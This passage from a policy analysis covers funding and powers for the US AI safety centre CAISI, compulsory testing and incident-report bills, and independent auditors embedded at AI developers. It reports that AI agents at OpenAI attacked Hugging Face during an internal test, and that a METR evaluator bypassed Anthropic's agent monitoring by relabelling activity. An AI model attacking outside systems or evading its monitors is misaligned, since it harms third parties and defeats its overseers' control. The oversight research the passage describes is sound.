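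| Part of the gap | What money can do | What needs a change in the law | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Raise pay, train officials | Exempt specialists from pay and hiring rules | Companies can still offer shares |
| Computing power | Buy or rent chips | Little | Closed models stay on the developer's computers |
| Private information | Hire people who can understand it | Compel access and incident reports, protect whistleblowers | Problems the company has not noticed |
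| Practical experience | Hire people who have it | Compel companies to share records of use | Officials still don't run a service used by millions |

### A budget for CAISI

The main funding proposal is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI gets now. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and could provide less than the authorised amount.

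Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that an earlier draft of his authorised $100 million a year for three years.

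A rough budget shows how much the pay gap matters. Suppose CAISI spends half its money on senior engineers and half on managers, support staff, computing and offices. A company pay package costs $1 million a year, the bottom of the seven-figure range. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay as many as 15 experts up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. Ordinary federal pay tops out at around $195,000, close to UK AISI's maximum. Pensions, insurance and other employer costs add 30% to the public salaries, while the company figure already includes them.

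| Pay per engineer | Engineers on $20 million | Engineers on $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company package, $1 million | 10 | 50 |
| Special rate for everyone, $290,000 | 26 | 132 |
| Ordinary top rate for everyone, $195,000 | 39 | 197 |
| What the bill allows: 15 at the special rate, the rest at the ordinary rate | 32 | 189 |

On these assumptions, $100 million would give CAISI a larger technical team than UK AISI has, while $20 million would give it a much smaller one. If computing and other costs took three-quarters of the budget, the figures in the first three rows would fall by about half.

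The limit of 15 experts matters more as the budget grows. Fifteen experts would be almost half of the engineers on a $20 million budget but only 8% on a $100 million budget. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove the limit, but withdrew that one too.

Matching company pay looks unrealistic even for a small group. Fifteen engineers at $1 million each would use three-quarters of a $20 million budget, and the most valuable researchers cost far more. A special salary scale can shrink the pay cut that recruits take, which may be enough for people who already want the job.

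Tours of duty, which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios favours, get round the pay problem by limiting the pay cut to a few years. But the shorter the tour, the larger the share of it spent on preparation. If security checks and training take six months, someone who stays for two years spends a quarter of the tour preparing, compared with an eighth for someone who stays for four.

Research on whether such moves lead to capture is mixed, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Quebec institute Mila. Some studies found that companies prefer to hire officials who had been tougher than average. Others found that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office, which would be half of a two-year tour.

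Von Knebel suggests making officials wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw, but acknowledges that this could deter good candidates. It would probably deter AI researchers, because two years in government followed by a two-year wait would keep them out of the leading companies for four years, and few skills in this field stay current that long.

In the EU, the policy group Pour Demain has called for at least 160 supervisors by 2030, about four times the number of people who worked on frontier model safety at the EU AI Office in summer 2026. At the top of the Office's advertised pay range, with the same 30% added, 160 people would cost about $25 million a year. The EU could afford that, but slow hiring and the restriction to EU citizens would be harder to overcome, and a bigger budget would not change either.

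### Training, computing power and shared tests

Training existing officials is cheaper than hiring from companies. Von Knebel recommends courses that raise the technical knowledge of a regulator's whole staff, and networks where officials from different agencies can share what they learn. A short course could help a manager understand an engineer who has found a jailbreak, though it won't teach a lawyer to find one. Managers need that understanding because they often make the final decision, as when FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts on Boeing aircraft.

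Von Knebel also warns that temporary experts can make an office more dependent if they leave without passing on their knowledge. He proposes that secondments include an explicit duty to teach. For example, an office could ask a visiting engineer to leave behind a working test and instructions for running it.

Public computing power would help people outside the companies and the government. On the same day in June that it approved H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This programme, a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computers, data and tools. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies".

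More public computing would let more people learn to study large models, and some of them might later work for CAISI. It would also help testers examine models with published weights, but not closed models.

Governments can also save money by sharing tests. UK AISI took five months to build its hardest hacking test, and a second country could use it at much lower cost. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries such as China that US law treats as adversaries. However, Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo plans a bill that would let American AI companies and universities work with Chinese counterparts on safety measures and testing methods, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

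H.R. 9363 would stop American governments at every level from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISI, but it would not restrict foreign governments. A developer might tell CAISI less if it expected the information to be shared with the EU AI Office, which can fine it.

### Fees from developers

Governments could also charge developers for supervision. H.R. 9363 contains no such fee. If the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. That would be 4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.2% for one that takes in $10 billion. Charging in proportion to revenue would reduce the burden on smaller developers, though the office would get most of its money from the largest.

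Fees can make a regulator reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Von Knebel cites the Food and Drug Administration, which relies on drug companies' fees to fund a significant part of its drug reviews. He links this to faster approvals and to more drugs being withdrawn from the market for safety reasons, but does not show that the fees caused either. His other example, the Federal Aviation Administration, is weaker because it gets most of its money from ticket and fuel taxes and the general budget.

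Relying on company fees would be riskier in AI than in medicine in one respect, because so few companies would pay them. If five companies contributed equally, losing one would cost the office a fifth of its income. Congress could reduce some of this risk by setting the fee by law for several years at a time, charging it whether or not a model passed its tests, and giving the office a fixed budget regardless of how much the fees raised. A separate charge for each test would be the worst design, since the office would then depend on developers returning as customers.

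### A legal basis, and a home outside NIST

CAISI exists because successive administrations chose to keep it. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte argues it is unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and wants a body with a long-term mission. Kratsios agreed that a legal basis was important but wanted the centre to focus on standards.

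H.R. 9363 would give the centre's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Both would have been useful in June 2026, when a national security memo left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. The bill would expire five years after becoming law, so it would not give the centre a permanent footing.

Much of what happened to CAISI in 2026 could still happen under the bill. It gives the director no fixed term, so the administration could again dismiss a director after four days. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, but officials could still tell the director to stop. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but the bill would give Congress only a yearly account of the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps.

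The bill would also keep testing voluntary and give the centre no regulatory power. Developers have supported that arrangement for some time. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the endorsers of a similar bill two years earlier. That bill also passed the committee but did not become law.

Under the clause on company information, the centre could not publish what a company provides without the company's consent, and American regulators could not use it against that company. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a developer has less reason to slant its reports if they cannot lead to a stricter rule. But if its documents revealed a serious danger, those regulators could not use them to make it fix the problem. The results of CAISI's own tests seem to fall outside the clause, although a developer might argue that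 they depend on a model it supplied.

The bill allows the commerce secretary only to study whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency within the department, and what extra powers and money it needs. A separate agency would have more status and might find it easier to set its own hiring rules. However, NIST has a reputation for neutral measurement, and the bill would have the centre follow the review procedures that NIST's laboratories use for their publications. A new agency would have to build that reputation itself while reporting more directly to a politician.

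### Compulsory access and incident reports

Government bodies cannot buy access that a company refuses to sell. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for binding standards set by the government.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry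 out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. President Trump's order of 2 June also provides for up to 30 days of government access, but only if the developer agrees.

Thirty days would give testers time for 16 consecutive runs of a hacking test that takes a model 42.6 hours, compared with two in five days. To complete 300 runs, they would need 19 copies of the model working at once instead of 150.

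But if the government misses its deadline for checking a model, the developer may release it anyway. An understaffed NSA team would let models through unchecked, so legal access would be of little use without enough money for staff.

Other bills would make companies report accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

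Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, yet the bill might not have required OpenAI to report that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it occurs outside structured testing, and covers only systems offered to others. The attack happened during an internal test and used a model OpenAI had not released. The reporting duty would be more useful if it depended on whether anyone outside the company was affected.

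A reporting duty also fails when managers don't know about an incident or prefer to call it minor. Employees may know about it or recognize that it is serious, which is the case for protecting whistleblowers. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before a House committee since May 2025. Protecting whistleblowers costs the government little, but it requires officials who can tell a serious technical warning from a workplace grievance.

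None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal basis and $20 million a year for CAISI | Approved by committee in June, no House vote reported |
| National AI Research Resource bill | Permanent public computing for research | Approved by committee in June, no House vote reported |
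| H.R. 8516, American Leadership in AI Act | Another legal basis for CAISI, among more than 20 proposals | In committee, not yet debated there |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, public risk plans and outside audits | In committee, with a co-author rewriting it |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports and shutdown orders | In committee |
| H.R. 3460, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for AI companies' staff | In committee, not yet debated there |
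| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA testing before release | Sent to two committees in November |

Obernolte had hoped to combine several of the bills for a vote in December. Any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new Democratic majority may favour stricter versions. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is expanding its reporting duties and may proceed without him. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that her version would let stronger state laws survive, whereas the original bill would have stopped states from adding their own obligations.

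Britain still relies on companies' cooperation, despite the Commons committee's call for statutory powers.

### Objections to a stronger agency

Putting the NSA in charge would probably mean fewer published results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on how a model helps with nerve agents would be dangerous. A civilian agency could still publish whether a model passed, what version it tested and whether the developer fixed the faults, without describing the attack. H.R. 9363 would allow such publication but not require it.

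Companies also worry about leaks. A government office that holds several developers' training details would be an attractive target, and the NSA has lost secrets before, most famously to Edward Snowden in 2013. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own systems, though those aren't safe either. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American developers.

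A compulsory review would delay releases by a month or two, which is a long time when leading models can be only months apart. The rule would apply to every covered developer, so a company that cooperated would not fall behind an American rival that refused. Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because an American review would not have delayed a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

Political control is the most serious objection after the events of 2026. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the company's models that also involved the Pentagon, according to Financial Express. An administration that could block any model on safety grounds might use that power against a company it disliked, and if the evidence were classified, outsiders would struggle to tell.

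Anthropic has proposed a way to limit this danger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company has shared with members of Congress. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

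Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to block, and the threshold is high. The law firm notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. But the test concerns what a model could do, so the government could still win without pointing to a past disaster. Review by a judge is also a sensible protection against a vindictive administration, whoever proposes it. Courts can be slow, so Congress might let the department pause a release for a few days while the judge considers the case. The department would still need its own engineers to explain the danger to a judge with no technical training.

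## Independent auditors and embedded evaluators

Governments could also get technical help from third-party auditors, which check a developer's safety claims and belong to neither the developer nor the government. The non-profit evaluator METR, for example, already works with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. An auditor is useful to a government only if it is free to report what it finds. That freedom depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what it may see, who reads its findings and who can end its contract.

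### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to unpublished company information. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their work would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

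The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and judges mainly particular systems | Best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
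| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, no audit a government could commission today would prove a developer had been honest. As with government tests, an AAL-1 audit that finds a fault is more informative than one that finds nothing.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Each report should therefore state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change.

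### What METR found inside the companies

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in the company's offices.

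The monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The METR employee could bypass the monitoring entirely by changing one setting to relabel an agent's activity. A separate bug, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours, left "subagents", the helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A government tester who can only send requests to a model would have had almost no chance of finding them.

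METR also ran a wider exercise that winter, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, and the companies answered a long questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI internally. They could have information removed from the report but had no right to approve it before publication. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

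METR was still willing to criticise a company that had given it access. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on the risks of automating AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

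The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to extra visits so that they could fill gaps in earlier drafts. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read the board. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

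According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms, but the published report explained how much the removals mattered.

All of this work depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic's three-week assessment was a one-off with only a tentative plan for another, and OpenAI could have refused to let anyone investigate its agents. METR has been careful not to overstate its authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of its earlier work with developers as "informal" pilots.

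### From the September pledges to the first contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team permanently. He promised that the team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

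The White House accord that six technology companies signed later that month also calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. The accord is voluntary, so this too depends on company consent. A developer could comply by choosing a friendly auditor and showing it very little.

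Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, a British AI consultancy that Accenture now owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has the technical staff, but a harsh report could hurt a partnership that earns it money from other work.

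On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier scheme, and METR is the only evaluator so far in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says evaluators should not own shares in the developer or take its funding, a standard that Accenture would not meet.

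OpenAI announced its first group on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They fall well short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend, while METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer:

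| | Recommended | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Broadly comparable to that of internal risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
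| Payment | No significant commercial ties, and no pay that depends on findings | METR takes no pay for risk assessments | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | No prior approval, and redactions only in narrow categories | One report, with redactions of non-public information and no results on internal-only models |

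The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because those models were behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them. The public will not see the complete findings, and the terms do not provide for sharing them with a government body. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

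Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the systems meant to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The evaluators may talk to OpenAI employees, but they may publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

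In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they do not keep Altman's promise. None checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, for example. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment will cover a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than auditing.

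Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, raised another objection in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. No evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

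Employees may be reluctant to talk to auditors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell an auditor. Boeing's representatives, who knew about flaws that the regulator missed, had similar reasons to keep quiet.

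Companies have security reasons for some of these limits. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company laptops in company offices reduces the risk of theft, which is one of the main arguments for embedding them instead of sending them files.

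### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Developers therefore still hire their own auditors. They also write their own frameworks, as under the Seoul commitments, so a developer could pass every audit even if its risk thresholds were far too high.

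Other proposals would give the state a say in who the auditors are. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private certification bodies. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, and would then be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. California's SB 813 proposed a similar system, and the state's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

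Competition between certifiers could keep costs down and encourage better methods. It could also reward certifiers for being less thorough, particularly when a certificate gives substantial protection in court. The framework includes safeguards against this. They would need to be strong, because a carelessly issued certificate could cause people injured through a model's misuse to lose a claim they would otherwise have won.

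Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They base the idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would have final approval of the body's standards. The government would need fewer experts for this than for testing every model itself, but it would still need some who can recognise a weak test, because without them it couldn't recognise a weak auditor.

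### Does it matter who pays?

Bond ratings offer a fairly clean comparison. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, while Moody's already charged bond issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during that period. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit.

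The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to have yearly audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the system in four ways:

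- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

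The researchers made the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The setting also differs from AI because a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's, while two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about whether an AI developer's monitoring is good enough.

Several AI evaluators avoid the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the developers they assess. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and computing credits. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. That is roughly seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, though the commitments may cover several years. METR's donors may have their own preferences, but a developer cannot punish it by cancelling a contract.

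A company can still refuse access next time, leaving the evaluator with nothing to evaluate. But five months after METR's critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is evidence against the fear that one bad review ends a relationship, although Anthropic was then under heavy public pressure to show that it welcomed scrutiny. A company under less pressure might have chosen differently, and if evaluators held back in private, there would be no public evidence of it.

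Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage, both used to work at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections to developers would be impractical because so few people have the skills. They prefer disclosure, rotation of evaluators and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a company it has assessed. Rotation limits cultural capture, which would come from the familiarity that grows over months in the same office, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

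### Making honest reports worth more

An auditor profits from a dishonest or timid report when the business it protects is worth more than the expected penalty. Suppose softening a report raises an auditor's chance of keeping a $1 million yearly contract by 30 percentage points, which makes softening worth $300,000. If officials re-check one audit in five and always detect softening in the ones they re-check, the penalty must exceed $1.5 million to outweigh the gain. If random assignment and pooled fees reduce the 30-point increase to two points, softening is worth only $20,000, and any penalty above $100,000 is enough.

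This suggests that changing who hires and pays the auditor is better than relying on punishment alone, especially since small non-profits could not pay large fines. But each remedy would need some adjustment for AI.

Random assignment works best with many auditors. If only four organisations were qualified to assess a frontier developer, each would audit the same company about once every four rounds, or once a year if audits were quarterly, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that company. The main benefit of random assignment would remain, because a developer could no longer reject an auditor that had embarrassed it.

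Pooling audit fees would stop a developer from rewarding its own auditor. Developers could still press as a group for a smaller pool, so its size should not depend on what they are willing to pay. The pool could also pay for computing. An inquiry can use $400,000 of computing credits in a few days, and evaluators now often get these credits from the company they are examining.

A second team re-checking an auditor's work would need access to the same systems soon after the auditor, before the developer changed them. Repeating a whole embedded assessment would be slow, so it would be more practical to re-run a random sample of the auditor's tests, or to plant a known flaw in a monitoring system and see whether the auditor finds it. Government testers could do some of this themselves, because checking a fifth of the work takes far fewer people than doing all of it.

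Charnock and colleagues want contracts to protect evaluators from legal action by the developer over good-faith testing, since an evaluator who fears a lawsuit will test less and write more cautiously. Brundage and colleagues would make such protection depend on following good practice. Neither proposal requires shielding an auditor that recklessly approves a dangerous system, and people harmed by that system could reasonably be allowed to sue the auditor.

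None of these remedies gives auditors a right of access to companies or establishes where they should send warnings. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and eventually, if the company still fails to act, to a government body. They accept that the last step will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because developers may refuse to host evaluators who can report them. A statute could guarantee access and require auditors to send their unredacted findings to a body with the power to act on them, such as the EU AI Office.
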